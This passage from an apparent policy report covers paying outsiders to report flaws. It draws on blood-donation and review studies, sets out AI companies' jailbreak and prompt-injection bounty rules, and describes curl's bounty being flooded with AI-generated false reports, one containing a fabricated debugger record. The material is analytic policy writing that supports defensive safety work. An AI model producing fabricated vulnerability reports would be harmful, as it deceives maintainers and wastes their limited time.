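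In Belgium, however, a small reward increased donations of plasma, the liquid part of the blood. The Flemish Red Cross gives donors thank-you coupons worth €1.50 each, one for blood and two for plasma. *Small Quasi-Cash Rewards* (Bruers, Ooghe and Schokkaert, 2025) found that telling donors about these coupons increased plasma donations by 4.6% a month, and adding a third coupon for plasma increased them by another 7.1%. Blood donations at the same centres fell by 3.3% a month, so some of the extra plasma probably came from people who would otherwise have given blood.

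A follow-up survey suggests that some donors wanted to return the favour and others took the extra coupon as a sign that the Red Cross needed more plasma. A payment can therefore convey good news about a task as well as the bad news that Bénabou and Tirole modelled. The donors were also used to coupons, so a third one was unlikely to make a favour feel like a trade. Together with the Haifa results, this suggests that starting to pay people for something they used to do for nothing is riskier than slightly increasing a reward they already receive.

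An AI developer could apply this by explaining why it is paying. If it offers $200 for reports about a particular kind of failure and says that its own tests keep missing such failures, researchers have less reason to think the sum measures how much the developer cares.

### Motivation before the payment

People who already care a lot have more motivation for payment to erode. *Don't pay the highly motivated too much*, by Zack Dorner and Emily Lancsar, measured how hard members of the public worked at a task before, during and after a payment. The payment improved performance only among people whose motivation was initially low, and it did not reduce their motivation afterwards. A large payment strongly reduced later motivation among the highly motivated. On average, a small payment worked as well as a large one while it lasted, which is close to the opposite of "pay enough or don't pay at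 all".

The blood studies partly fit this pattern. Goette and Stutzer found that offering a lottery ticket increased donations, particularly among less motivated donors. In a 1973 American experiment by Upton, compensation made people who had never given blood more likely to do so, but made previous donors less likely to give again. Macis doubts this finding because Upton mentioned the compensation while recruiting people, which could have affected who took part.

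If the pattern holds for AI safety, a bounty should do most to attract people who have never reported anything, such as a software tester who comes across a flaw. It could discourage the volunteers who already send a developer its best reports. A developer can't easily pay only the newcomers, since the volunteers would find out and might reasonably feel insulted. It could instead let everyone choose between cash and something else.

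### Whether others can see the payment

Dan Ariely, Anat Bracha and Stephan Meier tested in 2009 whether payment spoils a contributor's image. Participants earned donations for a charity by repeatedly pressing two keys on a keyboard, and some could also earn money for themselves. The extra money made people work harder when nobody else would learn how much they had done, but it made little difference when they had to tell the other participants. Participants who could not earn money for themselves worked harder in public than in private, so having an audience motivated people, and payment seems to have weakened that motivation.

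The charity option in Gothenburg fits the same explanation. In that group, 29 of the 39 students who took the examination gave the money away, which let them show they hadn't come for it. But Dorner and Lancsar found that a payment to charity did not improve performance, so giving contributors this choice may do more to avoid losing them than to attract new ones.

Developers often thank researchers by name, and some researchers announce their own bounties. In computer security, people can boast about a large bounty because it shows that the flaw was serious. Being paid probably hurts the image of people outside that culture more, such as a nurse who reports a dangerous answer from a medical chatbot. Paying her privately, or letting her give the money to charity, would be an easy precaution.

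### Cash and gifts

Most of the evidence that people prefer gifts to cash comes from asking them. *Do All Material Incentives for Prosocial Activities Backfire?* (2009) surveyed 467 blood donors in an Italian town. Some said they would stop giving blood if they received €10 in cash, but a voucher worth the same amount did not have this effect. Since a €10 voucher is no more useful than €10 in cash, the difference must come from what the cash means to donors.

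The behavioural evidence is weaker than one might expect. The successful American rewards were mostly gift cards, T-shirts and similar items, but the studies didn't compare them with cash of the same value. When Niza and colleagues separated the rewards by type, vouchers had the largest estimated effect, a 113% increase in the odds of donation. That figure comes from only two studies, and its margin of error runs from a 15% fall to more than a fivefold increase.

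AI companies could give researchers credits for using their models, since credits are useful to researchers and cost the companies less than the retail price. Such a gift might preserve the sense that sharing information is a favour. However, credits would be less useful to a freelance researcher with rent to pay. Cash is also the normal reward in software security, where it may not mean what it does to Italian blood donors.

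### When the reward ends

Titmuss quoted a Soviet survey in which only 72% of donors said they would keep giving blood if payment stopped. Donors seem less likely to quit in practice. In the Red Cross gift-card experiment, donations dipped briefly after the offer ended, partly because people had moved their appointments to coincide with it, but the offer had no long-term effect. Lacetera's review also describes schools in rural India where teachers were monitored and received incentives for attendance. Absenteeism fell during the scheme and stayed lower afterwards.

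Huffman and Bognanno got a different result with 39 workers promoting a mobile payment service at an American street festival. All earned $18 an hour for persuading passers-by to register by text message. After about an hour, 20 of them learned they would also receive $5 for every registration in the next hour. They signed up more people than the other 19 while the bonus lasted, but their output then fell over the afternoon and ended up lower than the others'.

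Tiredness could explain this, though a later survey of the workers gave little support to that idea. They may also have felt that going back to $18 an hour was a pay cut, which is not quite the same as losing interest in the work. A minority said the bonus had increased their motivation. The experiment involved few workers on a single afternoon, so it is weak evidence about what would happen over months.

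Unexpected rewards can also reduce voluntary effort. *Rewarding Altruism?* (Lacetera, Macis and Slonim, 2011), an earlier version of the Red Cross paper, reports that people who received a surprise reward were less likely to donate afterwards than people who had received nothing. This conflicts with the laboratory finding that surprise rewards do not affect intrinsic motivation. A developer therefore can't assume that a volunteer will welcome an unannounced payment.

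AI developers may end a bounty programme, since budgets change and many programmes start as short trials. A developer that wants to limit the damage should say at the start how long the payments will last. That may not be enough, because one of the experimenters told the festival workers that the bonus would last only an hour, and their output still fell.

### Paid online reviews

Online reviews are more like safety reports than blood donations are, because reviewers contribute information. A customer who describes a faulty product helps strangers and gets little in return, and most customers don't write anything. Shops and booking sites have therefore tried paying for reviews.

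Gordon Burtch, Yili Hong and colleagues (2018) worked with a large online clothing retailer in China. Some customers were offered money for a review, some were told how many other customers had written one, and some received both messages. Money increased the number of reviews more, but those reviews were not especially long. Telling customers about other reviewers increased length more, and the combination did best overall. Length is only a rough measure of quality, but the result agrees with what Cerasoli, Nicklin and Ford found about incentives and quantity.

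Payment can also change whose experience gets recorded. Andrey Fradkin and David Holtz (2023) studied an experiment in which Airbnb offered guests a coupon for reviewing places that had no reviews yet. The offer produced more reviews, and they were more negative on average. This suggests that guests with mediocre stays tend to keep quiet unless someone pays them. The extra reviews did not lead to more nights booked. In AI safety, payment might similarly bring out reports of near misses, which people often don't think worth mentioning. But the bookings result suggests that more reports don't help much unless they change what somebody does.

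Yacheng Sun, Xiaojing Dong and Shelby McIntyre (2017) found that after a shopping site with a social network began paying for contributions, members with few connections contributed more and well-connected members contributed less. The site didn't assign payment at random, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment would provide. The pattern fits the image explanation, though, because the well-connected members had the most reputation to lose.

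No published experiment appears to have tested whether payment changes how often or how well people report AI flaws or incidents, so any prediction has to come from other fields. Fees for reports of drug reactions are probably a closer parallel than product reviews, because a review takes a few minutes and rarely leads to a threat of legal action, while documenting an AI flaw can take days and may expose the contributor to legal and professional risk.

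| Condition | Direction of the effect | Strength of the evidence | Resemblance to safety reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of payment | Larger payments usually bring in more contributions; tiny ones can reduce them, especially where people were unpaid before | Moderate: large field studies, but they disagree about tiny rewards | Moderate: effort and risk are much greater in safety reporting |
| Initial motivation | Payment helps most when motivation is low; large payments may reduce high motivation | Moderate: one direct test, partly supported by blood donors | High for programmes that already have volunteers |
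| Visibility | Payment adds less when others are watching | Moderate: a direct experiment, with indirect support from Gothenburg | Mixed: security researchers may be proud of a bounty |
| Cash or gifts | Gifts seem safer than cash | Weak: mostly stated intentions | Low for professionals, higher for ordinary users |
| Withdrawal of the reward | Often no lasting loss, sometimes lower effort | Mixed: laboratory losses, little lasting change among blood donors | High for short trials of bounties |
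| Payment for information | More contributions, sometimes from different people, with uncertain gains in quality | Moderate: field experiments on reviews | Moderate: the product is similar, but reviews are quicker and safer to write |

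## Cash bounties for outsiders who find flaws in AI systems

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all pay outsiders for reports of some flaws in their AI systems. They normally pay only for findings that qualify, so a researcher can search for a month and get nothing. Each company writes its own rules, which affect what researchers look for, when they report it and whom else they may tell.

### From report to payment

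A researcher starts by reading the programme's scope, which lists the flaws the developer will consider paying for. She can then start testing if the programme is public, but for the private programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic she must first apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. She submits her report through a platform that runs bounties for many companies (Bugcrowd for OpenAI, HackerOne for Anthropic) or, for Google, through the company's own site.

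Staff then triage the report by checking whether the flaw is in scope, whether they can reproduce it and whether someone has already reported it. When OpenAI (2026) opened its safety bounty, it had its safety and security bounty teams triage reports jointly and let them move reports between the two programmes. Google's bounty staff try to reproduce a flaw and collect logs before they pass it to the team responsible for the product.

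The company offering a bounty also decides whether a researcher has earned it. OpenAI decides at its own discretion whether to pay and how much, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. The terms of Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) likewise refer to the company's "sole criteria and discretion". A researcher therefore has to value the bounty at less than the advertised sum, because the company may interpret the rules differently than she does.

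Reproducing a flaw is harder in AI than in most software because the same input can produce different responses. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, a review of a programme that began in 2023, explains that when staff can't reproduce a failure, they don't know whether they or the researcher made a mistake, or whether the failure just happens about once in a hundred tries. Staff would need about 300 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-hundred failure, but only five to have a 97% chance of seeing one that happens half the time.

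OpenAI sets its threshold at that easier level for one important category, text that hijacks someone else's AI agent. The attack must work at least 50% of the time. This saves staff a lot of work, but it excludes flaws that could do great damage. An attack that works once in a hundred tries would still succeed about 10,000 times against a million users. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises the threshold as far too high. The post also quotes a more flexible rule, under which OpenAI accepts less reliable attacks if the result is serious and the researcher can show it wasn't a fluke.

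### What the three companies pay for

| Programme | Open to | Pays for | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | Public | Harmful actions by agents, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, evasion of account controls | $7,500 |
| OpenAI Bio Bounty | Accepted applicants | Universal jailbreaks on biology questions | $50,000 |
| Anthropic Model Safety Bug Bounty | Accepted applicants | New universal jailbreaks on biology questions | $35,000 |
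| Google AI Vulnerability Reward Program | Public | Harmful actions, data leaks and other security or abuse flaws in AI products | $20,000 |

OpenAI launched its Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March 2026 for flaws that could cause real harm but don't count as security vulnerabilities. Most of the eligible flaws it lists involve AI agents, including prompt injection, in which an agent obeys instructions that an attacker has planted in something it reads, such as a web page. The programme excludes jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to produce what its safeguards should block. OpenAI's examples are jailbreaks that make a model use rude language or repeat information anyone could find with a search engine. OpenAI will consider other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and the researcher can propose a specific fix.

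To earn the full $7,500, a safety report must describe a severe, consistently reproducible problem and recommend what to do about it. OpenAI's maximum for security flaws is about 23 times as high. In November 2026 it raised the maximum for a single security report to $172,000 including bonuses, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026). Few reports of either kind will earn the maximum, but the gap gives researchers who can do both kinds of work a reason to choose security.

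The biology bounty concerns universal jailbreaks, which work across many questions instead of one. In April 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first person to get the model to answer all five biology questions with a single prompt. On 9 July, OpenAI (2026) made this a continuing private programme covering GPT-5.6 and later models, and doubled the reward to $50,000. The July announcement doesn't restrict the reward to the first success. Smaller awards for partial successes remain at OpenAI's discretion.

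Anthropic's programme is similar, but it pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak, depending on how detailed and accurate the model's harmful answers are. The maximum was $15,000 in 2024 and rose to $25,000 in the programme described in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025). Anthropic also gives accepted researchers free use of a model for authorised testing, whether or not they find anything. It has opened a separate HackerOne programme for jailbreaks that could help with cyberattacks.

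Google put its AI rewards into a dedicated programme in October 2025. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues are out of scope. However, the Effective Altruism Forum post lists harmful actions caused by a prompt injection among the flaws that earn the most. Google seems to pay for the damage an attack does rather than for the attack itself. The reward also depends on the product, so a flaw in Google Search earns more than the same flaw in NotebookLM, Google's research assistant.

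### Bounties across the AI industry

Most AI companies offer researchers less than these three do. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Woods and Li, 2025) examines the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors, drawn from product lists in nine categories published by the market research firm Gartner. The sample includes companies that develop models, sell AI applications or supply tools for building AI, but not those that have only added a chatbot to their website.

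Of these vendors, 40% paid bounties, 16% invited reports without paying for them and 8% provided only a contact address. The researchers found no reporting channel for the other 36%. Only 18% of vendors mentioned AI flaws at all, so a bounty programme didn't necessarily cover them. Piao and colleagues sorted the vendors into three groups.

| Group | Vendors | Share | Policy on AI flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
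| Proactive | 46 | 17% | Explains how to report them, though 8 vendors offer only a separate, unpaid channel |
| Silent | 115 | 44% | Accepts reports in general but has not updated its policy for AI |
| Restrictive | 103 | 39% | Has no reporting channel of any kind (96 vendors) or refuses reports about AI (7) |

"Restrictive" is a harsh label for the last group, because only 7 of its 103 members had decided to refuse AI reports. The rest may be young companies that haven't set up a security process. The 39% figure is also a poor guide to the best-known chatbots. Only 8% of model developers lacked a reporting channel, compared with 68% of vendors of data science and machine learning platforms, whose products outsiders may find harder to reach.

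Thirty-three bounty programmes published rewards that applied to AI flaws. Twenty used the same price list for AI flaws as for other flaws, nine paid more for AI flaws than for most others of similar severity, and four paid less. None paid more for an AI flaw than for the worst traditional one.

The study's record of policy changes ends in August 2025, and some of its findings are out of date. It lists OpenAI among the eight vendors with an unpaid channel for reporting AI problems, but seven months later OpenAI began paying the public for some of these reports.

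### What the rules encourage

Paying only for the first full success gives researchers a reason to hide partial findings. Suppose someone in OpenAI's April programme had a prompt that worked on three of the five questions, and thought she had a 20% chance of being the first to get it to work on all five. With a main reward of $25,000, continuing in secret would be worth $5,000 to her. If she reported the prompt, OpenAI might fix the weakness it used, and she would receive whatever OpenAI thought a partial success was worth. She would do better to keep quiet unless she expected at least $5,000 for reporting it. Doubling the main reward to $50,000 without raising the partial ones would make secrecy more attractive, because the same 20% chance would be worth $10,000.

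A single prize also gives each competitor low expected winnings when many people enter. If 50 equally skilled teams compete for $25,000 and one is sure to win, each team's expected winnings are $500. Once a team has won, the others have no financial reason to report a second jailbreak, even one that uses a different method and needs a different fix.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered a partial remedy: $10,000 for the first team that got answers to all the questions by using several prompts instead of one. A researcher could compare that sum with her chances of winning the main prize, which she can't do with a discretionary award. OpenAI dropped the $10,000 prize from its April 2026 terms. Anthropic's terms handle the problem better because one person's success doesn't use up the reward and the scale allows for less complete answers, although a jailbreak still has to be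 universal to qualify.

Google also pays only the first person to report a flaw, but it doesn't require anyone to complete a set challenge. People who delay reporting a flaw they have already found risk losing the whole reward to someone else, much as a scientist who delays publication risks losing priority. This encourages early reports as long as they are good enough to qualify.

Confidentiality terms can keep other developers from learning that their models have the same flaw. OpenAI's April terms made all prompts, findings and communications confidential. Anthropic forbids participants to disclose a jailbreak outside the programme without its consent, even after it has fixed the problem. If the imaginary researcher who found a flaw affecting five companies reports it to one of them under terms like these, the other four each remain exposed to $10,000 of avoidable damage unless the first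 company tells them.

Companies can pass the information on. Anthropic's terms, for example, let it share or publish anything participants submit, for safety research and similar purposes. But Longpre and colleagues found little sign that companies do so. The researcher who found the flaw has the most reason to care whether it gets fixed everywhere, but she has given up the right to share it herself. It would help to add a narrow exception that lets her tell the security teams of other affected developers in confidence.

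Google takes a more open approach, which it summarises as "we buy bugs, not silence". Researchers have to give it reasonable notice and time to fix a flaw before they disclose it, but Google doesn't try to control what they publish afterwards. This openness is easier for Google because it doesn't pay for jailbreaks. Publishing a repaired data leak is much less dangerous than publishing a method of extracting information about biological weapons, which might still work on another company's model.

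A bounty program's scope determines which harms people are paid to look for. Piao and colleagues counted how often vendors' policies put each kind of AI flaw in or out of scope.

| Kind of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false statements presented as fact) | 1 | 6 |

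The flaws vendors most often exclude resemble the harms that reach the news. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the publicly reported incidents the researchers linked to these vendors, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports about them. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the mismatch, because journalists are more likely to hear about an offensive chatbot than about a data leak that a company quietly fixes.

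Developers have practical reasons for these exclusions. Google's review points out that a jailbreak usually affects only the user's own session, which makes its impact hard to judge. Staff would also struggle to decide whether two jailbreaks are the same, and therefore who reported it first. There may also be an infinite number of jailbreaks. OpenAI has argued that problems with a model's behaviour don't suit bounties because engineers can't fix them individually. The biology programmes show one way round these problems, which is to use a fixed set of questions so that staff have something definite to grade. This works only for harms that a company can turn into a test.

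Even for flaws within a bounty's scope, the rules favour some contributors over others. A security researcher can reproduce a failure, demonstrate its impact and recommend a fix. A nurse who notices that a medical chatbot sometimes gives a dangerous dose probably can't do any of these things, although she may be the only person able to notice the problem. A bounty designed for security researchers gives her no reward beyond the intrinsic value of reporting.

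### What a larger bounty buys

Earlier research summarised by Piao and colleagues found that bounties for ordinary software increase the number of vulnerabilities people report, often at a lower cost than a company's own security work. This supports having a bounty, but a developer that already has one needs to know how many more valid reports it would get by paying more. Economists measure this by elasticity, the percentage change in reports divided by the percentage change in payment.

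Small differences in elasticity have a large effect on cost. Suppose a developer pays $1,000 for each of 100 valid reports a year and then doubles the payment.

| Elasticity | Valid reports | Total paid | Cost of each additional report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 110 | $220,000 | $12,000 |
| 0.5 | 150 | $300,000 | $4,000 |
| 1 | 200 | $400,000 | $3,000 |

These figures are invented and, as in the break-even example, include the extra money paid for reports that would have come in anyway. A low elasticity means the developer might do better to spend the money on faster triage or a wider scope, but the increase could still be worthwhile, since one additional report of a severe flaw could easily be worth $12,000.

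An elasticity measured in ordinary software may be a poor guide to AI. A software team can usually fix a bug for good, so each valid report leaves one fewer to find. If the supply of jailbreaks is endless, a higher payment could bring in many more reports without making the model much safer. The number of valid reports also depends on how reproducible the developer requires a flaw to be, and this requirement matters less when software fails the same way every time.

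In the private biology programmes, a higher reward can't attract people whom the company won't admit. Payment might also crowd out the motivation of people who already find jailbreaks for fun and post them on social media. A larger reward may attract more false reports too, which take up staff time needed to confirm the valid ones.

AI developers' published figures don't settle the matter. Google paid more than $50,000 for reports on generative AI in the first year, and had paid more than $430,000 for flaws in AI products by October 2025. But its products and rules changed over that period, and the totals don't show how many reports it received. In the first year, Google received over 140 reports, and about one in six led a product team to make a change, so it paid roughly $2,000 in bounties per change, not counting staff time.

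According to the Effective Altruism Forum post, OpenAI's results were much smaller. Its safety programme had rewarded only six findings at the time, and the average payment over the previous three months was $250, the minimum. The post dates the programme to July 2025, several months before its public launch. The post's author thinks the most likely reason for the small results is that OpenAI's systems were already fairly robust, but also suggests that few people may have known about the programme or that OpenAI may have applied its rules too strictly. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right because OpenAI doesn't explain what it has accepted and rejected.

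Researchers who see such results will care more about the typical payment than the maximum. If one report in five earns $250, the expected reward is $50. That covers one hour of the imaginary researcher's time, and she needs eight hours just to document a flaw. Raising the maximum to $15,000 would barely affect her decision unless she thought her flaw was exceptional. Publishing examples of accepted and rejected reports, as the forum post recommends, might affect it more, because she could then judge whether her own chance was better than one in five.

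Researchers who expect a developer to raise its bounties soon have a reason to delay reporting their findings. When OpenAI raised its security bounties in November 2026, it dealt with this by applying the new rates to reports still awaiting a decision and topping up bounties it had awarded in the previous 30 days. It introduced bonuses for well-documented reports and for loyal contributors at the same time, so a later rise in valid reports won't show the effect of the higher basic payments alone.

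### Secrecy and paid testing

The main argument for bounties is that they bring in people a developer would never think of hiring. Internal teams and contractors test a model for a limited time, while its users try it in situations nobody planned for and sometimes find a flaw by accident. The Effective Altruism Forum post argues that the flaws most likely to cause harm after release are those that internal testing missed, so outsiders are most useful at that stage. Bounties can also help before release. Anthropic's 2024 and 2025 programmes let researchers attack safeguards it had not yet released.

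A bounty also gives people a legitimate way to report the flaws they find. Anthropic lists this among the aims of its programme, and since May 2025 it has accepted reports of biology jailbreaks seen on social media and other public sites. Without such a channel, someone who has found a jailbreak can keep it secret, publish it or sell it, and may worry that admitting to it will lead to a ban.

Critics can argue that developers are buying silence, and the terms of the private programmes support this, most strongly where they cover flaws the developer has already fixed. Anthropic's and OpenAI's programmes both deal with biological threats, where publication could help an attacker, so their terms don't prove that either company wants to hide embarrassing results. But the same danger is a reason to warn other developers, and the terms don't commit either company to doing so. Promising to notify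 affected competitors within a fixed time, or to publish the number and severity of confirmed jailbreaks, would answer most of the objection without revealing how any jailbreak works.

Another worry is that companies could replace paid testing with bounties. Bounties are tempting for a company trying to save money because most people who search for a flaw never get paid. If 50 teams each spend 40 hours on a $25,000 challenge and one wins, the developer gets 2,000 hours of skilled work for $12.50 an hour. None of the three companies presents its bounty as a substitute for its own tests, but such cheap work could still lead a company to budget less for testing.

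A bounty is a poor substitute for contracted testing because it doesn't show how thoroughly anyone has looked. A contractor can tell a developer which tests she ran and what they failed to find. When a bounty produces no reports, the model may be safe, the reward may be too low or the best researchers may be busy elsewhere. Anthropic says it uses its programme to continuously assess how well its safeguards work, but it can judge that from the results only if it also knows how much effort participants have put in. Google's first-year review included a plan to give selected researchers grants to study jailbreaks and other flaws outside the scope of its bounty. The grants would pay them for searching even if they found nothing.

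## When rewards attract false reports

A bounty rewards valid reports, but it also encourages people to send anything that might pass for one, and somebody has to check every report. Its success therefore depends on both the number of reports and the confirmed rate, which is the share of reports that the recipient finds to be valid. The best-documented collapse of a confirmed rate happened at curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet. A small team maintains curl, which has perhaps 30 billion installations across phones, cars, games consoles and online services.

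### The curl bounty

curl opened its bounty on the HackerOne platform in April 2019. It offered $500 for a minor flaw and up to $10,000 for a critical one, as Brockmeier reports in *Open source security in spite of AI* (2026). For many years the money came from the Internet Bug Bounty, a fund that pays for flaws in widely used software, so false reports cost curl time rather than money. Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl and leads its development, announced the closure in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026). He counted 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and more than $100,000 in rewards, or about $1,150 each, and still considered the programme a success.

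False reports were common long before people used AI to write them. Of the 477 reports that curl had received by autumn 2024, 73 described vulnerabilities, 92 described ordinary bugs and 311 described neither. The team could dismiss most of the bad ones in minutes. Language models then made bad reports long, polished and plausible. One report from May 2025 described an attack on curl and included a crash record from a debugger, a tool for inspecting a running program. The record was fake, and the function cited in the report did not exist.

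Stenberg (2025) reported in *Death by a thousand slops* that, by July 2025, about 20% of the year's submissions were "AI slop" and only about 5% were genuine vulnerabilities. Each report occupied three or four of the seven people on the security team for half an hour to three hours each, and some of them had only about three hours a week for curl. Skilled researchers were still contributing, and the total of confirmed vulnerabilities rose from 73 in autumn 2024 to 87 in January 2026, roughly one a month, much as before. The share of reports that were confirmed fell because many more invalid reports were arriving.

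In January 2026, curl received seven reports within sixteen hours. Some identified real bugs, but none identified a vulnerability. ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions* (2026) quotes Stenberg as saying that he wanted to remove the incentive to send in "crap". curl stopped paying for reports on 31 January. It also moved its reporting to GitHub, which hosts its code, but returned to HackerOne a month later because GitHub's reporting tools were inadequate.

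| Period | Bounty | Platform | Reports | Confirmed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to autumn 2024 | Yes | HackerOne | 477, or under 2 a week | About 15% |
| 2025 | Yes | HackerOne | About 2 a week by July, 3 to 4 by September | Below 5% |
| February 2026 | No | GitHub | Fewer | Not published |
| March and April 2026 | No | HackerOne | About twice the 2025 rate | 15–16% |

### Why the confirmed rate recovered

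The numbers in that table don't fit well with the idea that money caused the false reports and ending the bounty stopped them. If curl had simply driven away people who were after the money, it would have received fewer reports, with about the same number of valid ones. Instead, the number of reports doubled. For every 100 reports in 2025, at most 5 were valid and at least 95 were not. For each of those 100, curl received two in the same length of time in 2026, and at a confirmed rate of 15.5%, that makes 31 valid reports and 169 others. The rate recovered because valid reports increased about sixfold, which is very unlikely to have been caused by removing a reward.

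Better AI tools are a more likely cause. Stenberg himself gives this explanation in Elektroniktidningen's *New problem* and says HackerOne did "basically nothing new" that could account for the change. His *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) lists more than 20 other projects whose developers told him they had seen the same trend. They include Firefox, whose maker pays bounties, and volunteer projects that don't. The list shows that projects could get better reports without ending a bounty, though not how common the trend was, because he gathered it through an informal social media poll.

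Other projects' experience in 2025 also weakens the case against bounties. HackerOne compared curl with other open-source projects that paid bounties, including Ruby, Node and Rails, and found that their report volumes had stayed flat or fallen slightly while curl's rose sharply. A developer attending one of Stenberg's talks said that his project had never offered a bounty but had still seen a 600% increase in such reports. A bounty was therefore neither enough to cause a surge nor necessary for one. Stenberg suspects that the bounty made curl's surge worse, but he admits that he doesn't know why curl suffered more than other projects.

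February 2026 might have shown whether ending payment reduced false reports, since the bounty had stopped and the better reports had not yet arrived. On 4 February, Stenberg thought that ending the bounty "may not make much difference". By the end of the month he said that the flow of reports had dropped substantially, but he couldn't tell how much of the drop was due to curl's move to GitHub. When curl returned to HackerOne in March, volume rose again, and the reports were now mostly good.

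The case is better evidence that a project can stop paying without losing its valid reports. People kept finding and reporting flaws in curl in record numbers, which eases the worry that motivation stays low after a reward ends. But AI had made those flaws much easier to find, so a project whose flaws still take weeks of skilled work to uncover might lose more by not paying.

A confirmed rate also depends on what the recipient counts as valid. In November 2026, Anthropic's free scanning service for open-source software sent curl 45 reports of vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, says the team confirmed five of them (11%). Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs at all, and one suggested a fix that would have created the vulnerability it described, so 41 of the 45 identified something worth fixing. The team had also begun to require more before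 calling a bug a vulnerability, which lowers the confirmed rate even if the reports are no worse.

Even good reports can overwhelm a small team. By mid-2026, curl was receiving more than one a day. It accepted no vulnerability reports between 1 July and 3 August except from customers with paid support contracts, according to Root.cz's *Projekt curl nebude v létě přijímat hlášení o chybách, vývojáři chtějí klid* (2026). Since 26 October it has asked people to report minor and medium flaws in public, so that outsiders can help assess them. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) accepts that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit the flaws, but says that the key maintainers are overloaded.

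### Google's pause

Google tried stricter rules before it stopped taking reports. Its open-source bounty, which began in 2022, covers software that Google releases for anyone to use, such as the Go programming language. In March 2026, Google complained of reports that included hallucinations about how a flaw could be triggered, or described bugs with little effect on security. It then required better proof, such as a reproduction of the flaw using its automated testing service, according to CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026).

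On 1 October 2026, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through the programme, blaming a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid". Reports from before that date are unaffected, and another programme may still accept reports of flaws affecting Google's cloud products (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). Google still accepts reports about the supply chain, the steps by which its code reaches users. It has promised only an update in the first quarter of 2027, although some news stories gave an end date for the pause.

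In October 2026, when curl had no bounty, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *ignore the slop* that made-up reports had practically disappeared since the spring. Google was still paying for reports and still complaining about invalid ones. This could mean that money continues to attract people who don't check their findings. But if "valid" means a confirmed vulnerability, about 85% of curl's reports are invalid too, and Google hasn't published how many of its rejected reports were hallucinations and how many were real but minor bugs.

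Google kept its Chrome bug bounty open but changed the rewards. SecurityWeek reports that some are now a tenth of what they were, while the most difficult attacks still earn up to $250,000. Google nevertheless expects to pay more across all its programmes in 2026 than the record $17.1 million it paid the year before. The cuts make sense if AI has made ordinary flaws easy to find, because paying highly for them would mostly reward people for running a tool that Google could run itself.

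### Cheap to send, expensive to check

A sender who doesn't care whether a report is true compares the expected reward with the cost of writing it. If the reward is $500 and one report in 20 earns it, sending a report is worth $25. When a convincing report took two hours at $50 an hour, it cost $100, so it wasn't worth writing for the money alone. If an AI tool cuts the cost to $1, the sender gains $24 on average from each report, and sending is profitable as long as more than one report in 500 succeeds. For a $10,000 reward, that threshold falls to one in 10,000. The lower threshold for larger rewards probably helps explain why so many people who wrote to curl called their findings critical.

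The recipient's costs don't fall in the same way. If each report takes two hours to check, the recipient spends 40 hours per valid report when 5% of reports are confirmed, and about 13 when 15.5% are. At $50 an hour, the 40 hours cost $2,000, four times the bounty. Two hours is a modest estimate. When three or four people each spend between half an hour and three hours on a report, the total is 1.5 to 12 hours. At 12 hours per report and a 5% confirmed rate, each valid report would take 240 hours.

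The same arithmetic explains why curl's maintainers felt worse after the confirmed rate recovered. In 2025, 100 reports took 200 hours and produced 5 valid ones. In an equally long period of 2026, 200 reports took 400 hours and produced 31 valid ones. Each valid report took about a third as much time, but the team spent twice as many hours overall. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) says that better reports take longer to assess, so the real increase in hours was probably larger.

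Stenberg's slides also quote an example from Contrast Security, which sells security tools. An AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings, or about 9 cents per finding. Having an engineer spend half an hour checking each one would have cost about $128,000, or $36 per finding. Contrast has a commercial reason to stress the burden of checking, but even if its estimate were ten times too high, checking would cost far more than scanning.

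False reports about AI are easier to produce than to check, whether or not the organisation collecting them pays for reports. Someone can ask a chatbot for a hundred plausible accounts of another chatbot misbehaving, and a public incident database that takes submissions from anyone would have to check them all.

### Ways to screen reports

Screening is difficult because measures that deter careless senders can deter honest newcomers more. Suppose the mass sender has a 5% chance of success and spends $1 on each report, as before. A newcomer thinks she has found a flaw and has a 30% chance of being right. She needs two hours at $50 an hour to write it up, and she values reporting it for its own sake at $40. These numbers are invented, except for the success rate in the last row, which was measured for AI-written fixes.

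| Rule | Mass sender's gain per report | Newcomer's gain per report |
|---|---|---|
| $500 bounty, no screening | +$24 | +$90 |
| Bounty cut to $50 | +$1.50 | −$45 |
| No bounty | −$1 | −$60 |
| $500 bounty, $26 refundable deposit | −$0.70 | +$71.80 |
| $500 bounty, one report per new account until staff judge it | +$24 per account | +$90 |
| $500 bounty, working proof required | +$23 | +$40 |
| $500 bounty, paid only for a working fix | +$4.50 | −$110 |

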